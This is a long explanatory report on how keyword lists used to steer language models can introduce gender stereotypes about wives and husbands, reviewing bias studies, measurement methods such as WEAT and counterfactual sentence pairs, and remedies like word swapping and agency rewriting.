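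The models then wrote descriptions and stories, 50 texts per group. Ostrow and Lopez looked for the words most distinctive of each group, meaning much more common in its texts than in the others. "Shoulders" was among the top five for men in all three models. "Kindness" was among the top five for women in two models, and "waist" was in the third.

Their two tables list each model's top five keywords and top five story words for every group, 105 of each in total. Only one word, "creative", appears in both tables for the same model and group, and it does so twice. Some mismatch is inevitable because one table lists the most frequent words and the other lists the most distinctive. Still, the keywords alone would give a reader little idea of what was in the stories.

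The plots were more negative than the keywords. One nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and a bisexual character was condemned as "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals". All three models often used words about struggle for nonbinary people, bisexual people and lesbians. Ostrow and Lopez object that this presents pain as the most typical part of these people's lives, even in a story that could have been about anything.

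"Courageous" and "resilient" can be read as ambiguous compliments, since they suggest that the person has something to endure. A keyword list for stories about a woman's wife could include "resilient", pass any check for insults and still push the stories towards discrimination as a theme. This is a guess, because the models in this study wrote their stories without a keyword list.

The stories are weaker evidence than the survey questions. The warmth and competence of the story words matched the human survey less closely, and 50 texts per group is a small sample. Ostrow and Lopez also switched off the safety settings because the models often refused. With the settings on, Gemini refused about a third of the prompts, though the answers it gave were similar to those it gave with the settings off.

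### Married couples and family words

Models can carry stereotypes about wives without always taking the husband's side. In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models 29 disagreements between married people and made them choose who was right. In one, the spouses disagree about whether to send their children to a private or a public school. The spouses had women's, men's or gender-neutral names, and the researchers swapped the names so that a model's preference for the person mentioned first would cancel out.

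All 13 models favoured women over men, with gender-neutral names in between. The published scores imply that when a woman and a man disagreed, GPT-4o sided with the woman about 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for Llama 2 70B and 82% for text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. The preference was stronger in disagreements about friends than in those about cooking or money, though each topic had only a few scenarios.

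In 16 of the scenarios, one spouse played the traditional husband, for example by insisting that the other stay at home with the children. The models tended to side with the other spouse, whatever their names. Levy and colleagues see this as a reversal of the stereotype that men should be in charge, but it may simply be good judgement. In another scenario, one spouse comes home drunk and wants sex and the other doesn't, and gender need not affect which of them a model sides with.

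These are judgments about who is right, so they don't show how a model portrays people. A model could agree with a wife in every argument and still show her working in the kitchen in every story it writes.

*ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, does include family words. It contains 640 short texts collected from 100 people. In 130 of the texts, the main person is a family member, described with terms such as "wife", "husband", "spouse" and "partner". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each text once as journalism and once as comedy, and the researchers checked whether the rewrites changed the person's gender or added one where the original gave none.

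When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the gender in less than 5% of cases. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", and did so more for family words and titles such as "Mrs." than for names and jobs.

Kotek and colleagues count any new gendered pronoun as an error, even when a model refers to somebody's wife as "she", so their scores don't show that family words carry the strongest stereotypes. Neutral words are a better test. For neutral names, jobs, titles and family words taken together, the models added "he" more often than "she".

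A few examples are closer to the stereotypes in question. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and nothing indicates Eli's gender. GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", which may reflect an assumption that the person cooking is a woman, that a husband must have a wife, or both. In another text, the writer is about to marry Kelsey and looks forward to calling her "my wife". Gemini made the writer a man, with a joke about Kelsey making "an honest man out of me". Such side effects were rare, at 2.2% of the data, and GPT-4o left the writer's gender open in a very similar text about a fiancée called Joselyn.

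If models make this assumption when they rewrite a finished text, they could also make it when they follow a keyword list. Replacing "spouse" with "husband" on the list might lead a model to write the other partner as a woman, even without the keyword "wife".

### The list, the model or the prompt?

A stereotype in the output can come from the keyword list, the model's own associations or the prompt. The experiment described at the start would separate the list's effect from that of the other two. In an invented example, cooking comes up in 10% of the stories a model generates about a wife when it has no list, in 14% when it has a list of harmless words such as "married", and in 30% when that list also includes "cooking".

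| Step | Change in stories with cooking | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| no list | 10% to begin with | the model and the prompt |
| add "married", "spouse" and "anniversary" | up 4 points | associations that the harmless words bring up |
| add "cooking" and "dutiful" | up 16 points | the stereotyped words |

If most of the increase came at the middle step, removing "cooking" from the list would help very little. Running the same test for "husband" would show how much of the cooking is linked to wives specifically and how much to married life in general.

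Separating the model's influence from the prompt's is harder, since a chat model writes nothing without a prompt. Researchers can only change the wording and see which stereotypes remain. The instructions in these studies could easily have affected the results. For most of the models, Pauli and colleagues began the prompt by calling the model "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups", which practically invites it to write differently to women and men. An ordinary request to write to a female friend might produce a smaller difference.

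Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, tried to separate the model's own bias from the effect of a more detailed prompt. Three models wrote short messages about energy and climate policy for women and men of different ages. Some prompts gave only the audience and the position to argue for, while others added a US region and a theme such as patriotism. With the detailed prompts, all three models used more confident language for men, including more words like "will" and fewer like "might".

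Islam concludes that the added context amplifies the bias, but the comparison is too uneven to establish this. The models wrote 1,320 messages with detailed prompts but only 48 with simple ones. Islam considered 48 too few to measure confidence, so there is no figure for the simple prompts to compare with. Word choices differed by gender under both kinds of prompt, and the simple ones produced more words about leadership for men, for instance. But Islam also measured these differences in different ways for the two kinds of prompt.

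Finkley and colleagues varied the prompt more evenly, having models continue a story in which an animal says it must go to the farm, the kitchen, the river or the store. The researchers chose the kitchen partly because people associate it with women, but the setting had no major effect on the animal's gender. A model already writing about a wife might still respond to "kitchen" differently.

The comparison between masculine and feminine attributes in children's stories is the best evidence that words like those on a list affect the output. The prompts were otherwise the same, so the model's general preference for male characters can't explain the difference. However, the comparison covers only words in a prompt and their effect on which gender appears. None of these studies used a logit bonus or a steering vector, which could have a larger or smaller effect.

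### Have newer models corrected this?

Much of this evidence comes from models that are at least two years old. Developers have tried to reduce bias since then, so newer models might produce fewer stereotypes, or might be biased in the opposite direction. The tests of models from 2025 don't show a steady improvement.

The study of talking animals tested the most recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its six models wrote 23,800 stories. In more than half, the models avoided gender by calling the animal "it" or repeating a phrase like "the bear". In the rest, female characters were almost absent.

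| Who wrote the stories | Male character | Female character |
|---|---|---|
| All six models | 40.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | not given separately |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% |
| People | 39.9% | 13.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female characters of the six models. GPT-5.1 had the strongest male skew, even though it was OpenAI's newest model in the test. The human stories are an imperfect comparison because they came from 1,327 readers of a data journalism site, who were given only the river setting. But the models avoided gender about as often as people did or a little more, and the characters missing from their stories, compared with the human ones, were mostly female. Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality can hide a bias instead of removing it.

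In the persuasion study, messages to women and men differed significantly more when GPT-5 wrote them than when the older GPT-4.1 did. GPT-5 refused most requests for political arguments, presumably because OpenAI restricts political persuasion aimed at particular groups. It refused 84.7% of these requests when the audience was female and 69.3% when it was male. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 46% and 40%, respectively.

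Some corrections apply only to people who don't fit a stereotype. In ProText, the models sometimes replaced "he" with a neutral word for a male florist or hairdresser. Kotek and colleagues never saw this happen when the person's gender fitted the stereotype. The rewritten text has no gendered word to object to, but it no longer shows a man in a job that people associate with women.

There are also signs of overcorrection. Finkley and colleagues cite Spillner's earlier finding that ChatGPT's stories had too many women in some jobs that men usually do. The preference for wives in marital disagreements could be another case, although it was strongest in text-davinci-002, which had no reported safety training. That preference was smaller in GPT-4o than in OpenAI's older models but larger in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 2 70B, so knowing that a model is newer doesn't help much in predicting which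 way it will lean.

Some requests also make gender unavoidable. A model can call a bear "it", but a wife is a woman, and the model still has to describe how she spends her time.

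## How can a list be tested before it is used?

A tester can first examine the words on a list for "wife" and then compare texts generated with the list. Examining the words is quick and catches the obvious stereotypes. Comparing texts takes longer but can reveal stereotypes that harmless words introduce. No published study seems to have tried the full procedure below on a list for steering text. The procedure combines checks that researchers developed for other purposes, mostly for measuring bias.

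### Examining the words

The first step is to write down what the list stands for, such as "a married woman". The next is to mark whether each word follows from that definition.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) sets six criteria for words that identify a gender, religion or age group in training data. A word must name the group or one of its members, be spelled correctly, refer to only one group and carry no stereotyped association, which excludes "nurse" from a list for women. The criteria also exclude compounds like "male developer", which a program might count twice, and personal names, because "Jordan" can be a man or a woman. Most of these criteria are too strict for a steering list, because hardly any word except "wife" would pass, and repeating "wife" doesn't make a text convincing. But the rule against stereotyped associations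 works just as well for steering.

The third step is to swap the gender of the role and see which words still fit. "A wife who loves cooking" becomes "a husband who loves cooking", which is an ordinary description.

| Word on the "wife" list | Follows from "a married woman"? | After the swap to "husband" | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| married | yes | still fits | put it on all three lists |
| woman | yes | becomes "man" | keep it, and put "man" on the "husband" list |
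| bride | only on the wedding day | becomes "groom" | use both words or neither |
| anniversary | no | still fits | put it on all three lists or none |
| cooking | no | still fits | suspect if only "wife" has it |
| dutiful | no | fits, but sounds less usual | suspect |

A word that still fits after the swap should be on both lists or on neither, depending on the definition. A married woman need not cook, so "cooking" can be left off both. Görge and colleagues recommend adding counterparts such as "bride" and "groom" wherever they exist. Counterparts still need checking, since pairs like "spinster" and "bachelor" differ in more than gender.

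Several people should mark the words independently, because a stereotype that one person shares may be obvious to another. If they have little time, they can start with the most common words. For lists written by a language model, Görge and colleagues count how often each word occurs in the texts under study, drop those that never occur, and have people check the most frequent ones. Starting with common words also makes sense for steering, since methods like PPLM raise the probability of common words the most.

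### Removing words and comparing texts

The suspect words then come off the list one at a time, while the prompt, the model and the control strength stay the same. If housework becomes rarer in the stories when "cooking" is gone, the word was having an effect. This can miss words that do the same job, as in this invented example:

| List for "wife" | Stories with housework |
|---|---|
| full list | 30% |
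| without "cooking" | 26% |
| without "kitchen" | 27% |
| without both | 14% |

Removing the two words separately lowers the share by 4 and 3 points, but removing both lowers it by 16, because either word still has much of the same effect when the other is gone. Separate removals can therefore understate how much such words matter, so words with similar meanings should also be removed together.

The test also needs enough stories. With 500 stories per list, the margin of error for the difference between 30% and 26% is about 5.6 points, so chance could easily explain that difference. With 2,000 stories per list, the margin falls to about 2.8 points, which is smaller than the 4-point difference. Removing a word also shortens the list, which can change how strongly it steers the stories. Replacing "cooking" with an equally common neutral word, such as "walking", avoids this problem.

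The last step is to compare alternative lists. Two or three people can each write a list from the same definition, and the model can generate stories with each one. If housework appears often in the stories from one list and rarely in those from another, the choice of words is responsible. If it is equally common with every list, it more likely comes from the model or the prompt.

Test prompts must not contain the stereotype themselves. Xu and Wang avoided pairs like "a doctor and a nurse" in their story prompts about two people, and used an attending physician and a general physician instead. Half of their situations involved conflict and half cooperation. In one, a couple must compromise on their careers to stay together. That prompt would work well for testing a list for "wife", because either partner could give way.

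Görge and colleagues also suggest treating a list as long enough once adding more words no longer changes the measurement. They call this a guideline, since it depends on what someone is measuring. A list could be long enough to keep a story on the subject of marriage and still lack words that would change how the wife behaves.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

A tester can also look for stereotypes without generating any text, by measuring which other words the listed words are close to. The best-known method is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. It uses four sets of words. X and Y are the sets under test, such as the words that appear only on the "wife" list and those that appear only on the "husband" list. A and B are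 the sets to compare them with, such as family words and career words. Each word w in X or Y gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine similarity of w to the words in A − average cosine similarity of w to the words in B

The effect size then compares the two lists:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

The similarities in this example are invented.

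| Word | List | Similarity to family words | Similarity to career words | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | wife | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| devoted | wife | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| provider | husband | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| handy | husband | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

The average score is 0.07 for the "wife" words and −0.03 for the "husband" words, a difference of 0.10. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all the scores, about 0.051, gives an effect size of about 1.96. That is close to the maximum of 2, even though no word is more than 0.08 closer to one set than to the other. The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate rather than how strong the associations are, so it would be the same if all the scores were ten times smaller.

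WEAT also gives a p-value. The words of X and Y are divided into two equal groups in every possible way, and the p-value is the share of divisions that produce a larger difference than the original one. Two sets of two words allow only six divisions, too few to be informative, while two sets of eight allow 12,870. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used sets of eight to compare women's and men's first names. The women's names were closer to family words such as "home" and "wedding", and the men's to career words such as "salary" and "office", with an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value below 0.001.

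*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows how easily the choice of words can change a test's result. With "masculine" and "feminine" as the comparison words, "door" came out as more male than "curtain". With "man" and "woman", "door" came out as more female. Both times, the effect size was the maximum and the p-value was 0. With one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in similarity. The p-value is uninformative too, since two words can be divided in only two ways and it can therefore only be 0 or 0.5.

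Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that WEAT can find a bias where none exists if the comparison words aren't equally common. Cosine similarity divides by the length of each word's vector, which depends partly on how often the word occurs. A word with the same connection to two others can therefore seem closer to one of them. For example, "spouse" is much rarer than "wife" in ordinary writing, so comparing the two could partly measure how common they are. "Wife" and "husband" are probably similar enough in frequency to avoid this problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't divide by the length. It measures how far a word lies along the direction from "man" to "woman", or along the main direction shared by several such pairs.

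*Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) cites an earlier study in which the bias that WEAT found against names typical of ethnic minorities closely followed how rare the names were. It also cites studies in which WEAT scores did not predict other bias measures well or match the bias of programs built on the embeddings. WEAT is therefore best used to find words in a steering list that deserve a closer look. A low score wouldn't show that the stories will be free of stereotypes, especially since the model that writes them has its own internal representations.

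*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) offers a newer test, which links words that people or models gave as free associations. A program activates a gendered word, lets the activation spread along the links and measures how much reaches stereotyped adjectives. All four networks, one from people and three from models, showed gender stereotypes, and the human network showed the strongest. Someone compiling a keyword list could use the same method to check how much activation travels from "wife" to "cooking" before including either word.

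### Different lists for the same idea

A researcher who wants to know whether book reviews portray women negatively needs a list of words for women, and the answer can depend on which list they use. Antoniak and Mimno tested this with six published lists and two sets of Goodreads reviews, 197,000 of romance novels and 136,000 of history and biography books. They trained word embeddings on each set of reviews and measured how close the words in each list were to a list of unpleasant words.

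All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for history and biography varied widely. With some lists, those two genres showed no clear difference in how unpleasant the words for women were, and with others they differed a lot. One list began with "woman", "girl" and "she", while another contained "nanny", "counselor" and "socialite", so the lists didn't really measure the same thing, though all stood for "female".

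The pairing of words also mattered. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found a gender direction by taking pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she" and looking for what their differences have in common. When Antoniak and Mimno did this with New York Times articles, one direction accounted for much more of the differences than any other. When they shuffled the words so that the pairs no longer matched, no direction stood out. But for words about social class, shuffling pairs like "richest" and "poorest" produced a direction that explained more of the differences than the one from the original pairs. Even obvious pairings need to be tested, because they aren't always the best ones.

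The measure had more trouble telling similar lists apart. The more similar two randomly generated lists were, the less of their differences a single direction explained (a correlation of −0.67). In an extreme case, the measure could barely separate published lists of surnames for Black and white Americans, which both included "Harris" and "Robinson". Good lists for "wife" and "husband" should share nearly all their words, so this kind of measure might miss the few that differ, which are the ones that matter.

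In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues repeated the experiments. The original code wasn't available, so they rebuilt everything from the original paper's description and emails with Antoniak. They confirmed that different lists for "female" gave very different results, that shuffling the pairs usually weakened the gender direction, and that similar lists were harder to separate in the Wikipedia texts used in the original experiment.

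They also ran the similarity test on other texts. The pattern held for the New York Times but was almost absent or slightly reversed in the two sets of Goodreads reviews. A second measure checks how far apart the two lists end up when a program ranks the whole vocabulary. By this measure, similar lists were harder to separate in all four sets of texts. The general warning about lists therefore seems sound, but the strength of any one effect depends on the texts and the measure.

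### Common words can look like stereotypes

Another way to test for a stereotype is to give a model a sentence with a gap and see which word it gives a higher probability. StereoSet, a widely used test, has pairs like "The male is strong" and "The male is weak". It measures how often the stereotyped word gets the higher probability, and a score above 50% is counted as bias.

*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) reports a swap test on StereoSet. The test changed the gender in 250 pairs of sentences, so that a sentence about women became a control sentence about men. If the model's preference came from a stereotype about women, it should have disappeared after the swap. RoBERTa, an older model that fills gaps in text, preferred the supposedly stereotyped word in 71% of the original pairs and 64% of the control pairs. Among the original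 pairs that counted as biased, 39% showed a stronger preference after the swap.

The model prefers the stereotyped words partly because they are more common. A model may prefer "lazy" to "diligent" for anyone, because people write "lazy" more often. The model's preference correlated moderately with how much more common the stereotyped word was in books, at 0.41 for the gender sentences, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for professions.

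Pikuliak and colleagues suggest subtracting the preference in the control pair from the preference in the original pair. By this measure, RoBERTa still showed a gender bias on average, but the old and new scores agreed on the direction of the bias in only 56% of sentences. They also noticed that the new score often flipped when they changed the tense of Slovak sentences such as "Women don't know how to", followed by various activities.

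A similar problem occurs when a test changes only the group. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, which had to continue "Boys" or "Girls". The numbers are average log-probabilities per token, and a number closer to zero means a more likely continuation.

| | are good at math | are bad at math |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
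| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |

The useful comparison is between "good at math" and "bad at math" within each row. The model finds both continuations likelier after "Girls", perhaps for reasons unrelated to mathematics, so "good at math" alone would suggest that it favours girls, and "bad at math" alone would suggest the opposite. "Good" scores 0.11 higher than "bad" for boys and 0.04 lower for girls, so the model associates boys with being good at maths more than girls, by 0.15. This is essentially the subtraction Pikuliak and colleagues proposed.

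Across nine model setups and four languages, Stepanova and colleagues found that comparing only two sentences gave contradictory results of this kind for 17% to 30% of the stereotypes. They recommend comparing four sentences for each stereotype and wording it in several ways. For "cooking", a tester could compare "My wife is a good cook" and "My wife is a bad cook" with the same two sentences about a husband.

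Some sentences can't go through this test unchanged. Stepanova and colleagues left out "Working women can't be good mothers", because swapping "women" for "men" would also require changing "mothers". Many sentences about marriage have this problem, because "wife" usually appears with other gendered words, like "her" and "bride".

### When one list both steers and scores

Bias is harder to measure in generated text than in a single sentence. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a common approach in which a program compares every word in a text with a ready-made list and calculates the share or score of the biased words. The result depends on which words are on the list.

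In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, for example, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 120 recommendation letters for people of different ages and occupations, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph. They then counted words from nine lists, which they published in the paper, and compared the two sets of letters using odds ratios. An odds ratio above 1 means that words from a list were more common in the letters for Joseph.

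| List | Some of its words | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | ambitious, logic, reckless | 1.25 |
| Agentic | assert, daring, outspoken | 1.18 |
| Ability | talent, smart, genius | 1.08 |
| Leadership | executive, manage, lead | 1.07 |
| Standout | superb, remarkable, best | 1.06 |
| Professional | office, business, career | 1.00 |
| Communal | help, caring, warm | 0.91 |
| Feminine | gentle, quiet, submissive | 0.85 |
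| Personal | home, wedding, wife | 0.84 |

The pattern fits familiar stereotypes, but the experiment used only one name for each gender, so part of the pattern could be due to the names. The nine results also aren't independent, because the lists overlap. "Force" is on both the masculine and agentic lists, and "child" is on both the feminine and personal lists. Counting words also misses their meaning in context. One letter calls an actress "a true force to be reckoned with", where "force" would count as masculine.

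These lists were made for recommendation letters and would work badly for stories about wives. "Wife" is on the Personal list, so every story about a wife would score on that list, whatever she did. None of the nine lists includes "cooking", "laundry" or "dutiful", so a story in which she dutifully cooks and does laundry all day could score low for femininity.

Using the same lists for both steering and scoring would be a serious problem, because the test would also miss whatever the developer failed to think of when choosing the words. Suppose a developer removes all the Feminine and Personal words from a list for "wife" and then checks the stories with those two lists. The score would probably improve, since the program no longer promotes the words that the test counts. But the wives could still spend their days in the kitchen, because neither list has a word for that.

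Scoring a text with the same list that guided it can reward the text for merely repeating the keywords, so Yang and Klein scored with new words. But they derived those words from the original list, so the two lists could have some of the same gaps. A scoring list that other people compiled from a different source would be more independent.

A milder circularity affected a second experiment by Wan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca, wrote letters from biographies. They found the ten nouns and ten adjectives most typical of the letters for each gender, picked out the words that fitted their nine lists, and used WEAT to test whether these were stereotyped. Seven of WEAT's eight family words match entries on the Personal list. The selection also removed words that fitted no stereotype, such as "weekly", which probably made the effect look larger. It didn't guarantee the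 direction of the effect, though, since ChatGPT's typical adjectives for men included "kind" and "generous".

The second experiment had a better safeguard because Wan and colleagues gave the models matched versions of the same biographies, with the names and pronouns changed to those of a man or a woman. In letters based on one biography, ChatGPT wrote that a woman could "collaborate well with others" and that a man was "a true original". A reader can see differences like this by comparing the letters, without relying on a list.

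Comparing the full vocabulary is another way to find unexpected words, but it also finds words that aren't stereotypes. ChatGPT's most typical nouns included "man", "father" and "actor" for men and "woman", "mother" and "actress" for women. A tester can use the definitions from the first step to set such words aside before looking for stereotypes such as "cooking".

### Asking models or people to judge

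Reading the whole text can reveal a stereotype that no list contains, such as a wife giving up her job without anyone discussing it. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether responses were stereotyped. Two of the researchers also judged 150 of those responses to check the model. Its judgments matched theirs almost as well as theirs matched each other. This is encouraging, but two researchers from the same project may share views that other readers don't.

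Judges can also disagree. Xu and Wang used several models to judge which character in a story had the higher social status. For stories by GPT-4o, two judges both gave women the higher status more often, one by 13 points and the other by 25. For stories by a small Qwen model, one judge gave men the higher status more often, by 3 points, and the other gave it to women more often, by 4 points. A tester who used only one judge might therefore report a bias in the wrong direction, at least when the gap is small.

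Models may also rate some stereotypes as less harmful than people do. In *StereoTales* (2026), models and 247 people in the UK rated how harmful 1,580 associations were. The models gave lower ratings than people to stereotypes about marital status, age, income and several other attributes. The average gaps were small, between 0.13 and 0.31 points on a scale that went up to 5, but marital status is directly relevant to a list for "wife". Asking a model a factual question, such as who cooks in the story, would probably be safer than asking it whether the story is harmful.

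A judge may react to the words "she" and "wife" rather than to the events in a story. Pauli and colleagues found that replacing such words with neutral ones made little difference, but the words appeared in only 11% of the messages to women and 13% of those to men, compared with 98% and 73% of the political arguments. They would appear in almost every story about wives and husbands.

The same replacement could test the lists. A tester could change "wife" and "husband" to "spouse" and all the pronouns to "they", then ask readers to guess which list produced each story. If the readers guess right much more than half the time, the stories still differ in some way beyond the definitions, and the readers can point to the passages that led them to their guesses.

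## How can stereotypes be reduced without losing control?

Developers can reduce stereotypes by changing the texts a model learns from, rewriting its sentences afterwards or changing the keyword list. The remedies with the most evidence balance features that a program can count, such as male and female words or active and passive verbs. In most tests they reduce fluency only slightly, but they can leave stereotypes in the story, such as a wife who cleans from beginning to end.

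### Wives in a fantasy game

*Queens are Powerful too*, an early study by Dinan, Fan and colleagues, compared three remedies on the same data. The data came from LIGHT, a collection of conversations set in a fantasy text adventure. Crowd workers invented the characters and wrote a persona, or short self-description, for each. Pairs of workers then played the characters.

One wife spends her days "cooking and cleaning" so her husband comes home to a meal and a tidy house. When she meets a merchant, she talks mostly about dust, and he tells her that "we should both do our jobs". One husband, by contrast, wants to provide for his family and tries to be strong.

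Three people checked the personas for offensive content, and just over 2% of the personas were flagged by at least one of them. Nobody flagged the farmer's wife who describes herself as loyal and loving, or the village woman who washes and cleans all day. A check for offensive content can easily miss stereotypes like these because they aren't insulting.

Among the personas with a clear gender, there were also more male ones (258) than female ones (159), and the personas contained almost three times as many references to men as to women. In the conversations, 73% of the gendered words were male, compared with 50% in ConvAI2, another set of conversations between personas.

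Dinan and colleagues trained a model on Reddit comments and then on LIGHT. They sorted human replies by whether they contained male words, female words, both or neither, and had the model write its own reply at the same point in each conversation. Where the human reply had only female words, nearly 78% of the model's gendered words were male. In one reply, the model wrote "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom." Across the four groups, the male share ranged from 78% to 90%, compared with 73% in LIGHT. This is bias amplification, though the Reddit comments, where about 70% of gendered words were male, may have contributed.

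### Balancing the gendered words

Swapping words takes the least work of the three remedies. A program copies every conversation that contains a gendered word and, in the copy, replaces each such word with its counterpart from a list of pairs, so "grandmother" becomes "grandfather". The model then learns from both versions. This balances the number of male and female words, and it can also weaken a stereotype, since a conversation about a wife who cooks for her husband gains a copy about a husband who cooks for his wife. But a simple swap makes grammatical mistakes ("her" can correspond to "him" or "his"), and it leaves words that aren't on the list unchanged.

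Dinan and colleagues also collected new data. Workers changed the gender of existing personas by hand and invented new characters. The researchers asked for strong, diverse characters without stereotypes, such as a woman who loves exploring. The workers still created three times as many men as women, so the researchers left out the new men. They also told workers to treat the sexes as equals when playing the characters. This produced 507 new conversations, an addition of about 6%.

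The third remedy uses training labels, as CTRL did. A program labels each training reply by whether it contains male words, female words, both or neither. The user later chooses the label for the model's own replies.

The table shows the results of each remedy alone and of all three together. The last column gives the overlap between the model's words and those of the human reply, from 0 to 100, as a rough check on quality.

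| Training | Male share where people used only female words | Gendered words where people used none | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| original data | 78.0% | 2.37% | 11.4 |
| swapped words | 56.2% | 0.88% | 11.6 |
| new conversations | 72.1% | 2.76% | 10.4 |
| labels | 2.7% | 0.14% | 11.4 |
| all three | 7.1% | 0.14% | 12.0 |

The labels look far better than the other remedies, but the test gave them an advantage. The program took each label from the human reply, which a real user would not have, so the label indicated which kinds of gendered words the model should use.

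Choosing one label for the whole test is more realistic. With the label for no gendered words, at most 0.24% of the words in the combined model's output were gendered, and the overlap was 11.6, slightly above the original model's. With the label for only female words, the male share was between 7% and 16%, but the overlap fell to 10.6, as it did with the label for only male words. Both drops are unsurprising, because about 61% of the human replies contain no gendered words.

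Human judges compared conversations with the original model and with the combined model set to avoid gendered words. They found it harder to guess the speaker's gender with the combined model, but considered both models' conversations equally engaging. The test used short fantasy conversations and a small model, so the result may not hold in other settings.

The word lists didn't include "hag" or "wench", both common in LIGHT, so a reply that used either word could count as free of gendered words.

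A larger problem is that text can show stereotyped behaviour without using gendered words. In LIGHT, the wife tells the merchant that the room will take a while to clean, and nothing she says to him contains a gendered word, so a program would label all her lines as neutral. A user could choose the neutral label, get a perfect score and still have a wife who talks only about cleaning. Dinan and colleagues suggest that a classifier for sexism could replace the word lists.

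### Giving characters stronger verbs

Verbs can make a character seem passive without mentioning gender. In *PowerTransformer*, Ma, Sap and colleagues (2020) give the example of a woman who "daydreams" about being a doctor while a man "pursues" the same dream. They built a system that rewrites such sentences to raise or lower a character's agency, the ability to act deliberately and change things.

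The system uses a lexicon that marks verbs as having high, neutral or low agency. It removes the marked verbs from a sentence, adds a label for the desired level and has a model rewrite the sentence. During the rewrite, a logit bonus makes every verb in the lexicon with that level more likely to be chosen. The lexicon works as a keyword list, but its verbs describe a way of acting instead of a topic.

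On sentences from short stories, 77% of the rewrites had the desired agency without the bonus and 89% with it. The bonus also made the rewrites slightly less fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, rose from 70.6 to 76.8. In a separate test, the new system reached the desired level of agency 86% of the time, compared with 13% for a version of PPLM that uses a trained classifier.

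These percentages are partly circular because the same lexicon was used to choose the verbs and score the results. Human judges did agree that the system controlled agency better than the systems it was compared with, but they thought the version without the bonus preserved the meaning better. For example, the system changed "Allie was failing science class" to "allie was taking science class", which gives Allie more agency by removing her problem. That change might be acceptable in fiction but not in journalism.

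Ma and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions of women in 767 film scripts. Men had more agency in the original scripts, but the rewrite reversed this. In a statistical model that linked agency to gender, the coefficient for high-agency verbs went from 1.2 in men's favour to 62.6 in women's. A coefficient that large suggests that a high-agency verb was almost enough to identify a character as a woman. The researchers present the reversal as a success, but it replaces one imbalance with another. It also leaves the share of male characters at 68%. On their project page, *Controllable Debiasing*, they call the film test a pilot study and say that nobody should rewrite a whole film this way without human supervision.

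Agency differs from power, which is control over a situation. Someone who begs for mercy has less power than someone who demands it, although both act. Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2022), in *To Prefer or to Choose?*, therefore extended the system to control both agency and power. Their program looks for verbs similar to the original, and a classifier estimates the agency and power of each in that sentence. The program then makes verbs with the desired levels more likely to be used. For example, "Hanna prefers to work on her terms" becomes "Hanna chooses to work on her terms".

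Researchers compared the two systems on film summaries. Six people also ranked the rewrites from both systems and from a simpler version of the new one, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Measure | Ma and colleagues | Stahl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Desired agency, by lexicon | 54.4% | 44.8% |
| Desired power, by lexicon | 35.3% | 48.4% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 134 | 158 |
| Average rank for agency | 1.96 | 1.67 |
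| Average rank for power | 1.99 | 1.69 |
| Average rank for meaning | 2.15 | 1.69 |

Lexicon scores and human judgments rank the systems differently on how well they control agency. I trust the human judgments more, because the lexicon can't score a sentence whose verb isn't in it.

Neither system gives firm control, since random guessing among three levels would be right about a third of the time. Some rewrites also make little sense, such as "tristan is sensed to flee to cornwall". Stahl and colleagues warn that a change in power could turn a victim into a perpetrator. They intended the rewritten sentences to be used as training data but didn't test whether a model trained on them would be less biased.

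Stronger verbs in a keyword list for "wife" would help if the stories show her waiting and obeying. They would do less about the housework, because a character can act with more agency and still be the one doing the laundry.

### Neutral role names

Most people who write a keyword list can't retrain a model, but they can choose other words. The simplest change is to replace "wife" and "husband" with "spouse" or "partner". *Adhering, Steering, and Queering* (Strengers, Qu and colleagues, 2020) discusses this and other ways of treating gender in generated text. The paper is conceptual and uses invented examples, so it can explain the trade-offs but not measure them.

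Neutral words lose information. For example, the invented headline "Men need to do more to help around the home, study finds" loses the finding that men do less if it is changed to say that everyone needs to do their bit. A story about an unfair marriage has the same problem if the keyword list allows only "spouse".

Gender-neutral words can also reduce control. "Partner" can mean someone who co-owns a law firm, and methods like PPLM don't distinguish between senses, so the word could steer a love story towards office topics. "Spouse" is clearer but sounds stiff in dialogue.

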